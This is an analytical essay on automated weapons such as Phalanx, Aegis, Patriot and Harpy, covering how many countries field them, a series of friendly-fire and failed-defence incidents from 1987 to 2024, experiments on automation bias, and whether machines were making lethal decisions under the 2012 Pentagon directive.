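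Autonomous navigation and target recognition developed separately because they are difficult for different reasons. There are few obstacles in the air or at sea, so an aircraft can travel a long way by following a list of coordinates. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most military "autonomous navigation" worked this way. Target recognition software has relied on target libraries since the 1970s and works best on large, distinctive objects such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. It produces many more false matches in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

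SIPRI's figures show the same split across a much larger group of machines. By April 2017 its dataset covered 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, 195 unarmed and 11 unclear. Of the 336 that could move, 277 could direct their own movement in some way. Only 154 of the 381 had any automated targeting functions, and 56 could collect or process other kinds of intelligence by themselves.

Of the 195 unarmed systems, 184 could guide their own movement, but only 23 helped with targeting. Of the 175 armed systems, 83 could guide their own movement and 130 had a targeting function. Some of this contrast arises because SIPRI deliberately included in its sample air-defence guns and missile batteries, which do not need to navigate, and unarmed robots with other kinds of automated functions. The figures are good evidence that the two abilities often occur separately, but not of how common each is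 among all the world's weapons.

The 154 systems with targeting functions break down as follows.

| What the system could do | Number |
|---|---|
| Help a person who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Help a person, with no clear evidence on whether it could also attack by itself | 31 |
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Find targets for others, while carrying no known weapon | 24 |

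The US Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a surveillance drone, found targets for other machines. It can plan its own route and classify the objects it detects, but it is unarmed.

The 49 systems that could attack by themselves made up about 13 per cent of the dataset. SIPRI lists them as 19 air-defence systems, 17 active protection systems, nine loitering weapons, three sentry guns and Taranis. An active protection system guards a tank by shooting down incoming rockets and missiles. Many of the 49 never entered service, including five loitering weapons that governments cancelled. SIPRI records about 30 as in use.

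Even the figure of 49 includes systems it should not and omits others it should include. It counts two sentry guns, Samsung's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, although SIPRI describes them as alerting an operator, who then takes control. It leaves out Aegis, which Boulanin and Verbruggen describe elsewhere as having a fully automatic mode. It also leaves out the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, probably because the Netherlands was not among the 12 arms-producing countries that SIPRI searched.

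### How many countries had automated defences?

The two best-known counts are far apart. In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences. In a 2017 survey, SIPRI found at least 89 with automatic air defences.

For CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz picked examples of weapons that could attack by themselves under human supervision, then used public sources such as manufacturers' websites, government documents and news reports to find which countries had each one. Their appendix lists 16 systems. Six are for air and missile defence, including the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, and ten protect vehicles. They also counted countries still developing such a weapon. South Africa, for example, is on the list only because of a vehicle protection system due in 2015.

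The CNAS figure is a minimum. The appendix says that 25 navies used the Phalanx but names only 16. Some of the other nine may be on the list because of another weapon, but the total leaves out any that are not.

SIPRI recorded which countries used each system in its dataset. Its count of 89 countries covers only air defences, but SIPRI defines these more broadly, as weapons that can "potentially" attack by themselves. Its map of these countries labels the weapons "automatic" or "semi-automatic", so SIPRI can count a country that has a missile battery that needs a person to fire it. The oldest type still in use was the S-75 Dvina, a Soviet missile system from 1957.

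Neither survey explains the gap, but most of it probably comes from this difference in definition. CNAS counted countries whose weapons could fire without approval, while SIPRI also counted countries whose weapons only prepared the shot. CNAS's short list of examples accounts for some of the rest. The two years between the surveys probably matter little, because most of the weapons were decades old.

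SIPRI's data also suggest that 30 was too low even by the CNAS definition. SIPRI's list of air defences that can attack autonomously includes the Skyguard, a Swiss anti-aircraft gun system with 35 users, and the AK-630, a Russian naval gun with 19. Neither is in the CNAS appendix. If SIPRI classified the Skyguard correctly and each user is a country, at least 35 countries had an air defence that could fire by itself. The true number was then between 35 and SIPRI's broader total, though that total could also be too low. Almost all these weapons predate 2013, so the range for that year would be similar.

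Vehicle protection systems were much rarer. SIPRI found only ten countries that had developed them or bought vehicles equipped with them. Scharre and Horowitz, writing for CNAS, classify these systems as supervised because people in the vehicle can switch them off. SIPRI's Boulanin and Verbruggen disagree, pointing out that the systems act too fast for anyone to authorise or supervise a particular shot. One German system reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. Both descriptions are accurate, since the crew can prevent further shots by switching the system off but can't react in time to stop one already under way.

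### What public sources leave out

Boulanin and Verbruggen relied on industry guides, company websites, press releases, newspapers, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, but often could not, and they marked entries that had conflicting or too little evidence. Some errors remain, such as a tracking range of 3,000 kilometres for a Chinese gun system, which should presumably be 3,000 metres.

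The survey also excluded guided missiles and torpedoes from its main counts because cataloguing them would have been a separate project. Britain's Brimstone missile is therefore not among the 49.

The totals count types of system rather than individual weapons. Taranis, a single test aircraft, counts as one, and so does the Phalanx, which has hundreds of guns on ships around the world. The totals can show how many designs engineers have automated, but they are a poor measure of how much of the world's firepower could act by itself.

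The totals also don't show how forces set their weapons. The South Korean company DODAAM built its Super aEgis II sentry gun to carry out an entire attack by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes, so the company added safeguards and a choice of modes. According to DODAAM, every current user has chosen the mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire.

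## How well did people supervise automated weapons in combat?

In most of the best-documented combat accidents with automated weapons, a person made the last decision to fire but acted on bad information or at the wrong moment. Only a few involved a machine firing by itself before anyone stopped it. This record suggests that requiring an operator to unlock a weapon before it can fire, as buyers of South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun chose to do, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Armed forces publish too little about their automatic weapons for outsiders to work out how often either kind of mistake happens.

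| Case | Weapon and setting | Who made the last decision to fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Phalanx on standby | Nobody fired | 37 sailors died |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Aegis missiles, on the captain's order | The captain | 290 people died on an airliner |
| USS *Jarrett*, 1991 | Phalanx in automatic mode | The computer | Bullets hit a friendly battleship |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | Phalanx in an exercise | An officer, too early | A US aircraft crashed and its crew survived |
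| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Computer classified the target | The crew | Two airmen died |
| Patriot and a US F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode | The computer | One pilot died |
| USS *Gravely*, 2024 | Phalanx, mode not published | Not published | The gun destroyed a missile |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Aegis missiles, mode not published | The captain | A US jet crashed and its crew survived |

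### The *Stark*'s gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out. Sharp found that the Phalanx stayed on standby throughout the attack and that the ship never fired a weapon.

The crew had about eleven minutes' warning. Their radar detected the Mirage at 20:58, 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) away. At 21:03 a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, who was directing the ship's weapons, for permission to radio a standard warning. The officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The aircraft fired its first missile at 21:07 and its second a minute later. The first missile hit the ship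 at 21:09.

The sailor who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50 without telling the officer in charge. An ensign who went to take over the weapons console at 21:07 first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

The captain later said that the gun had been in manual mode, according to the Associated Press's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. An official told the AP that the gun should still have sounded an alarm in that mode. Sharp's finding that the gun was in standby is a simpler explanation for why no alarm sounded.

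The ship's receiver for detecting enemy radar signals also had a missile warning tone. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the receiver's operator had turned the tone off because it sounded too easily and was distracting. False alarms had led the operator to trust the machine too little, the reverse of automation bias.

Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That is plausible for the ship as a whole, which also had missiles and launchers for chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar), but less certain for the Phalanx gun alone. The attacking missiles came from near the edge of the area the gun could cover, so the ship would probably have had to turn. The gun had also sometimes failed one of its tests, and the crew had not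 fired it since 22 March. They wrongly believed they could practise only in approved areas.

The crew had some reason to be relaxed. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months, and the United States treated Iraq almost as an ally. Leaving the gun in automatic mode for a whole patrol would have endangered friendly pilots. But the crew could have prepared to fire without letting the computer decide. Three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer *Coontz*, the destroyer's crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship side-on, loaded a missile and armed the chaff launcher, and the pilot never turned towards them.

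### Did the *Vincennes* crew misread good data?

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key himself. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, and the airliner never came within its range.

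Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988) compares the data Aegis recorded with what the crew said.

| | What the computer recorded | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet (3,950 metres), climbing | 7,800 feet (2,380 metres), descending |
| Speed | 385 knots (713 km/h) | 445 knots (824 km/h) |
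| IFF reply | Mode III, which all aircraft can send | Mode II, which only military aircraft send |
| Type of aircraft | Not identified | Iranian F-14 fighter |

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. After the findings leaked, *Time* ran a story headlined "Blaming Men, Not Machines".

The evidence for blaming the crew is strong. They hit the airliner just over seven minutes after detecting it, and Rogers knew of it as a possible threat for less than four of those minutes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment onto the floor. After someone called the contact an F-14, a sailor coordinating tactical information repeatedly reported that it was descending, eventually shouting. The Navy's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment"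 as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously change what they perceive to fit what they expect.

Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed these reports on without checking the display on his console. He later testified, "I reacted to people". Another officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning and continued.

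But the equipment contributed to the initial error. To request an IFF reply, an operator set a distance and direction, and that setting did not move with the aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and left the setting there for almost 90 seconds, by which time the airliner had flown roughly ten kilometres. A military aircraft on the ground probably sent the reply, which carried a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the setting follow the selected aircraft.

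The displays also made the height easy to get wrong. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height as it changed. Smaller displays gave it as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous number to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused height with distance, which really was falling, or read out distances that others took for heights. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the large screens show "ascending" or "descending".

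The computers also changed the airliner's track number, from 4474 to 4131. About four minutes later, 4474 belonged to a different aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the *Vincennes* reported for the airliner, and one crew member called up the old number for five seconds. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence, but reusing the number so soon made it easier to confuse the two aircraft.

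The crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, read the aircraft's height correctly. Several of them thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged that it was no threat. This supports the view that a crew could read the data properly, but the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

Senior officers disagreed about whether these errors changed the outcome. Crowe thought they did not, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings could also have attacked from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view is more convincing, because Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire and was still weighing the evidence.

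Both explanations of the disaster are therefore partly right. The equipment helped create the false F-14 label, and people kept believing it despite correct altitude data. The crew trusted one another's spoken reports over the computer, so this was not automation bias. Work attributes the disaster to overload and thinks better automatic data processing might have prevented it.

An automatic firing rule might have spared the airliner, depending on how the crew had written it. The public cannot check which rules were active, because the published report leaves out the section about them.

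### Guns that hit the wrong thing

The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired by itself on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The *Jarrett* was accompanying the battleship USS *Missouri*, which was shelling Iraqi positions ashore. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, a British destroyer reported a likely missile after its crew saw smoke on the coast. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The *Missouri* launched chaff, which drifted down between the two ships. The *Jarrett*'s gun, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the bullets hit the *Missouri*.

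A Pentagon review of depleted uranium in the Gulf War, published in 2000, reports four hits from two to three miles away and no injuries. Other accounts mention one slightly injured sailor. Many accounts link the accident to a real missile attack earlier that day, but The War Zone treats the accident as a separate, later incident.

The public record has too little detail to show why chaff passed the gun's tests for a target. A chaff cartridge leaves its launcher quickly, but the strips soon slow to the speed of the wind, which should be well below the gun's minimum target speed. The computer may have measured the cartridge before it slowed down, or the crew may have set a low minimum.

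None of the published conditions covers what lies behind the target. That also mattered in October 1989, when the amphibious ship USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone in an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Bullets struck the bridge of another ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The gun had fired at the right target, but its computer was slow to detect that the drone had already been destroyed.

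On 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 2,400 kilometres west of Hawaii, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it on a long cable. Both crew members ejected and survived. The investigation concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered firing before the A-6 had left the gun's range.

Supervision failed on the *Yūgiri* because someone activated the gun too early. The officer wanted it to hit the target, but the order to the computer did not specify which of the two objects was the target. The aircraft was in front, so it came within range first. The crew could have prevented the accident by waiting to activate the gun, and they had plenty of time because the exercise was planned.

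### Patriot in 2003

The best-studied accidents on land happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew fired at it, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its path and speed fitted the stored criteria. They covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew requested an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

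The crew's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had little information about other aircraft in the area. They may have trusted the computer too much, but the case is hard to interpret because they had almost nothing to check it against. Even an entirely sceptical crew might have fired, because waiting would have looked like letting a missile hit them.

Soon afterwards, the pilot of a US F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

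On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The battery's computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer at the battalion headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready nothing else prevented a launch.

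The person who gave that order had probably forgotten, or never knew, what it would do in that mode. A supervisor watching for a permission request from the machine would have had no reason to expect a launch.

A 2005 Defense Science Board review found that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. It had also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The board noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With that many flights, even a very unlikely fault could kill someone.

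Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. Any particular friendly aircraft had a tiny chance of being hit, but almost one in five of the targets that Patriot fired at were friendly. A pilot planning a flight cares more about the first figure, while an operator deciding whether to trust the computer's label needs the second.

The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak connections between batteries and the rest of the force, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended involving operators more.

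John Hawley thought this would not be enough by itself. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years, and after the accidents the Army asked him to study Patriot's operators. In *Patriot Wars*, published in 2017, he argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. They have little to do for hours, then must suddenly understand a situation the machine has been handling. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did too little to prepare crews for these errors.

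Hawley also criticised training that consisted mainly of routine drills, which teach an operator which button to press when a missile symbol appears but not how to recognise that the symbol is wrong. Hawley concluded that automating a weapon increases the skill its operators need, although armies often hope to save on training. This is a stronger recommendation than just keeping a human in the loop, because it specifies what that person must be able to do.

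### Experiments on automation bias

An experiment can compare how people do the same task with and without a computer's help, which an accident inquiry cannot do. For their 1999 paper *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task in which they kept a marker on target and watched gauges. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

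On six occasions the aid failed to report a problem. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these problems, while students with one responded correctly to 59 per cent. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

These students had correct information on the same screen, which the Patriot crew lacked. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the Tornado accident that people stop checking. But the students had little training, and nobody's life depended on them.

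In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 25 airline pilots in a simulator missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures the researchers had planted. The computer also gave a false warning of an engine fire while the engine's instruments stayed normal, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Like the *Vincennes* crew, they had false memories that supported what they had done, so experience does not reliably protect people from this error.

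In a 2007 experiment closer to combat, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman asked 18 people to match enemy targets with friendly weapons, using software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Correct advice made people faster. When the more reliable software was wrong, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. This suggests that a "recommend fire" signal is riskier than a display that helps an operator compare speed, height and identity.

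The effect also varies between people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence tended to distrust its advice, those with a little tended to trust it too much, and those with more were better at judging it. The result supports Hawley's case for deeper training, but the participants were members of the public, so it doesn't prove that such training works for missile crews.

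### The Red Sea

Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at ships in late 2023, giving navies their most intense experience of air defence in decades. On 30 January 2024, USS *Gravely*'s Phalanx destroyed a missile about a nautical mile from the ship. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have hit the ship about six seconds later.

This is a rare public example of the gun succeeding in combat. It shows why a crew might want the gun in automatic mode, but the Navy has not published which mode it was in. A person operating the gun in manual mode could have fired in time if they had been expecting the signal.

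In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at a drone that it could not identify and that no ally had claimed. The drone was an American Reaper, and it survived only because both missiles failed for technical reasons. Like the crew of the *Vincennes*, the *Hessen*'s crew had asked about the contact and treated the lack of an answer as evidence that it was hostile.

The most serious known mistake of the campaign happened on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Both crew members ejected just before the missile hit. About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile from the cruiser turn towards them. Their pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

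The Navy released its investigation a year later. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The IFF equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working, and the people on watch did not know that. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

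The crew of the *Vincennes* got the aircraft's height wrong even though the computer had it right. The crew of the *Gettysburg* needed to recognise that their equipment was giving them an incomplete picture. This is harder than reading a display correctly, because a missing friendly reply looks the same whether the aircraft is hostile or the receiver is broken.

The Navy still blamed the captain. It found that the decision to shoot "was neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. SeaWaves, quoting the Navy's summary, also lists the lack of joint training. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind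 the error.

People tried to stop the attack. Commanders recognised the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, and other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Scharre and Horowitz had argued that a supervisor who is too late to prevent a wrong first shot can still prevent later ones. On the *Gettysburg*, people controlled the weapon, but a minute was not enough time to stop the attack.

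Navy officials told The War Zone that they had found the IFF problem across the fleet and had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults since the accident. They also started 15 training initiatives. The software repairs may prevent the same fault, but they would not help a crew notice a new one.

The public account of USS *Spruance*'s engagements in 2026 gives only the number of targets, not how the crew controlled the weapons.

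### The shots nobody publishes

The published cases are biased towards failures. A navy has to explain shooting down its own aircraft, but it has good reasons to keep quiet about an automatic mode that worked, since an enemy could use the details. In January 2025 the US Navy said its ships had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles and 160 five-inch shells in the Red Sea over 15 months, but it did not say how many of these shots a computer had started.

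Without such totals, accidents cannot show which mode is safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that ships fired 500 times in automatic mode and 50 times in manual mode, and hit one friendly aircraft in each. Manual mode would have ten times the rate of mistakes, though the modes would look equally dangerous to anyone who counted only the accidents. Even the rates would not show which mode is safer, because crews might have used manual mode for harder cases, such as boats and unidentified aircraft.

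Cases where operators correctly held fire are even harder to count, because switching off the gun when a contact turns out to be friendly usually leaves no wreckage and leads to no public inquiry. The *Vincennes* investigation provides a rare record of such restraint. In the month before the disaster, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Nearly all of these encounters ended without anyone outside the Navy hearing about them.

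A warship's challenge could endanger a civilian aircraft even when the pilot obeyed and the crew did not fire. On 8 June 1988 the crew of the frigate USS *Halyburton* ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn. The pilot turned and nearly collided with another airliner.

### Is half a second enough?

Peter W. Singer described a half-second veto for C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx. A person who is expecting a signal can press a button in about a quarter of a second, so half a second is long enough for an operator to act on an existing doubt, but too short to form a doubt and check it.

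The time a supervisor has to intervene varies by weapon. A Phalanx supervisor may have 8 to 18 seconds. Human Rights Watch reported that Germany's Mantis, a gun system for protecting bases, can fire 4.5 seconds after detecting a target about three kilometres away, but could not establish whether an operator could override it. C-RAM fires if its operator hesitates. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to a rocket but needs an operator to order the launch, so the rocket gets through if the operator hesitates.

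Defenders of automatic weapons reply that people exercise the real control earlier. Work points out that designers limit such weapons to particular classes of target, and that commanders limit the area and duration of a search. Crews can also take Aegis and Patriot out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft are nearby. Singer partly agrees, placing the human role "mainly in the initial programming of the robot", but he and the defenders disagree over whether that is enough.

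The accidents support the defenders' account of where control lies. The *Stark*'s crew left their gun on standby, the *Jarrett*'s crew left theirs in automatic mode near a ship that was launching chaff, and the *Yūgiri*'s officer gave the order to fire too soon. More time to veto would not have protected the *Stark*, and better decisions beforehand would have made a veto unnecessary in the other two cases.

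But the same accidents show how easily people get those earlier decisions wrong. The *Jarrett*'s crew could reasonably have chosen automatic mode when they heard that a missile was coming. It became a bad choice when the *Missouri* launched its chaff, and by then they had only seconds to change modes.

The reply is weakest for Patriot, because its crew could choose whether to fire at the Tornado but could not narrow the system's stored description of an anti-radiation missile to the ones Iraq had.

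## Were machines already making lethal decisions in 2013?

Whether machines were already making lethal decisions in 2013 depends on what counts as a "lethal decision". By then, several weapons could choose a target and attack it without a person's approval. One of them, a Patriot battery in automatic mode, killed a US Navy pilot in April 2003 when it fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. But apart from landmines, which explode under anyone who steps on them, nobody had documented a machine selecting a human being as its target.

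### Four answers

Heyns and Human Rights Watch said no. Both treated the weapons in service as precursors that were merely automatic or still under human control.

Paul Scharre considered the Harpy already a fully autonomous weapon. Robert Work classed Aegis and Patriot as supervised autonomous weapons, in service since the 1980s. Others argued that machines decided nothing, because people had programmed them and switched them on.

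Heyns's answer does not fit his own definition of a lethal autonomous robot. He wrote that the important element was the robot's "choice" of a target and of lethal force, and a Harpy chooses which radar to attack.

Heyns used "automatic" only for machines that work in structured, predictable surroundings, such as household appliances. The Harpy searches open country, so calling it automatic does not solve the problem.

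The term "automated" suits the Phalanx better, though only the conditions that would make it fire were predictable. Nobody on the USS *Jarrett* had planned for chaff to drift past while the ship's Phalanx was in automatic mode.

The answer "no" is also less certain because Heyns counted a supervised machine as a lethal autonomous robot if nobody could realistically override it. C-RAM nearly meets that test if its operator really had only half a second for a veto, though Heyns listed it as less than a lethal autonomous robot.

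Work's answer follows from the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, which includes weapons that a person supervises. His answer is right for Aegis only in Auto-Special mode and for Patriot only in automatic mode. When a crew approves each launch, the computers only prepare the shot.

Scharre and Work do not contradict each other, because someone who uses "fully autonomous" only for weapons that nobody can stop will apply it to the Harpy but not to Aegis.

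### Missiles, radars and people

Many of the targets these machines chose had nobody inside. When a Phalanx destroys an anti-ship missile, its program has decided to attack, but it is hard to call that decision lethal. The debate about killer robots was mainly about machines attacking people.

Heyns's central moral objection was about machines killing people, so it does not apply to a gun that shoots at missiles. He asked whether it was "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if robots could obey the law of war and saved lives on average. He meant the killing of enemy fighters as well as civilians. If it was inherently wrong, that would override every argument about how well the machines performed.

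The best defence of Heyns's claim that lethal autonomy had not arrived is that "lethal" means aimed at people, which would exclude both the Phalanx and the Harpy. But Heyns never put that limit into the definition, and readers who applied the definition as written to the listed weapons reached a different conclusion.

Aircraft and radar stations fall between missiles and people as targets, because the machine selects an object but can kill the people in or beside it. The Phalanx program tests a contact's movement without checking whether it has a pilot, but the captain who selects automatic mode knows that most military aircraft have one. A Harpy looks for a radar signal, and its explosion can kill the soldiers operating the radar.

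The Patriot accident of 2003 was different again, because the program decided to fire at a target that did not exist. A pilot died whom neither the program nor the crew had chosen to attack. This was a lethal decision only if the phrase covers decisions that kill someone by accident.

Of the six systems Heyns listed, only the South Korean sentry gun was meant to fire at people. If its disputed automatic mode existed, the gun could have selected a human target by itself, but nobody has shown that it ever did.

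### Does deciding require judgement?

Alistair Burt, the British minister who answered for the policy in 2013, said the human element in ship defences came from the people who set their parameters. On this view, the Phalanx carries out a human decision, much as a timer does.

This argument would excuse any weapon, because people would also program and switch on a robot that hunted men through a city. Heyns accepted that people would stay in this "wider loop" but still wanted a moratorium. As with an Aegis rule, what matters is how much the people who set the parameters knew about the target.

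A stronger reason to deny that machines decide is that a decision to kill requires judgement. Under the law of war, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Heyns noted that lawyers explain this rule with ideas such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. The published conditions for a Phalanx to fire include no such judgement. By this standard, no weapon in 2013 made a lethal decision, and either a person had made it earlier or nobody had.

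Defenders of automated weapons can use that conclusion to reassure people, but Heyns used it as an objection. "Machines lack morality and mortality", Heyns wrote, and should therefore not have power over life and death. Someone has to make the decision and bear its consequences. It may be true that the machine is only following a program, and that may be what the critic objects to.

The philosopher Peter Asaro turned this into a legal argument, which Heyns reports. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants "to be commanded by a person". Asaro read the law of war as implicitly requiring a human to decide to use lethal force, and concluded that any death resulting from a machine's decision is arbitrary. But a Phalanx in automatic mode is under its captain's command, so the convention's wording alone does not rule it out. Asaro must also show that commanding a weapon means deciding on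 each attack. If it does, his argument applies to a gun that shoots down a piloted jet as much as to a robot with a rifle.

The table sets out the main meanings of "lethal decision" and the answer that follows from each.

| Meaning of "lethal decision" | Had it happened by 2013? | Deciding cases |
|---|---|---|
| A program selects a target and attacks unless someone stops it | Yes | Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode |
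| A program selects a target and nobody can stop the attack | Weapons built to do it were in service | Harpy |
| A program makes such a choice in open, unpredictable surroundings | Depends on how open a patrol area is | Harpy |
| A program's choice of target kills someone | Yes | Patriot, April 2003 |
| A program selects a person as the target | No documented case, except landmines | Korean sentry gun, if its automatic mode was real |
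| A machine weighs whether killing is justified | No | None |

The most useful questions for regulating weapons are who selects the target and whether the target is a person. An inspector could at least try to answer them from a weapon's design and settings. The philosophical question of whether a machine truly "decides" is less useful, because a navy could win that argument without changing its guns.

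### What the Pentagon allowed in 2012

The US directive of November 2012 made both distinctions. The Department of Defense sent three classes of weapon through its ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which could use lethal force.
- Autonomous weapons with a human supervisor, for "local defense" of crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, or of bases with people in them, against attacks that came very fast or in great numbers. These weapons could not select people as targets.
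- Autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-physical force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Any other autonomous weapon needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the armed forces fielded it. They had to check, among other things, that it allowed appropriate human judgement and that lawyers had reviewed it.

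The class of supervised defences seems to describe weapons the United States already owned. A Phalanx on a destroyer fits the class, as do C-RAM and Patriot when they protect a staffed base. Gubrud concluded that these were the only autonomous weapons using physical force that the policy authorised in advance, while it "basically green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons against every kind of target. The existing defences had long since passed the two stages at which approval was required, so nobody had to reconsider them.

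Whenever a system was changed after its first operational tests, engineers had to check that its critical safety features still worked. Regional commanders needed the senior officials' approval to modify a weapon to operate outside the three classes. A software update that let the Phalanx fire automatically at swimmers would have needed that approval, while an update that improved its missile tracking would have needed only testing.

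Aegis is harder to classify, because the policy set no distance for "local" and Aegis missiles fly far beyond the ship. An Auto-Special rule that covers missiles heading for the ship within 30 kilometres is plainly onboard defence. That label would be much harder to justify for a rule that covered aircraft passing at 150 kilometres.

The exclusion of people as targets also did not mention aircraft with pilots, although the Phalanx could fire at them automatically. The Pentagon presumably regarded an aircraft as an object. If so, the exclusion protected a soldier walking towards a base but not a pilot flying towards a ship.

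The directive governed only American forces, but applying its rules to foreign weapons shows where its limits lay. An American copy of the Harpy would have needed senior approval, because it searches for radars and nobody can supervise it after launch. The Korean sentry gun in an automatic mode would also have needed senior approval because, although it defends a fixed post, it would select people as targets. Taranis, as BAE described it, would have counted as semi-autonomous. The directive did not apply to the X-47B, which was unarmed, or to munitions that an operator guides by laser, such as a Hellfire guided by a Reaper crew.

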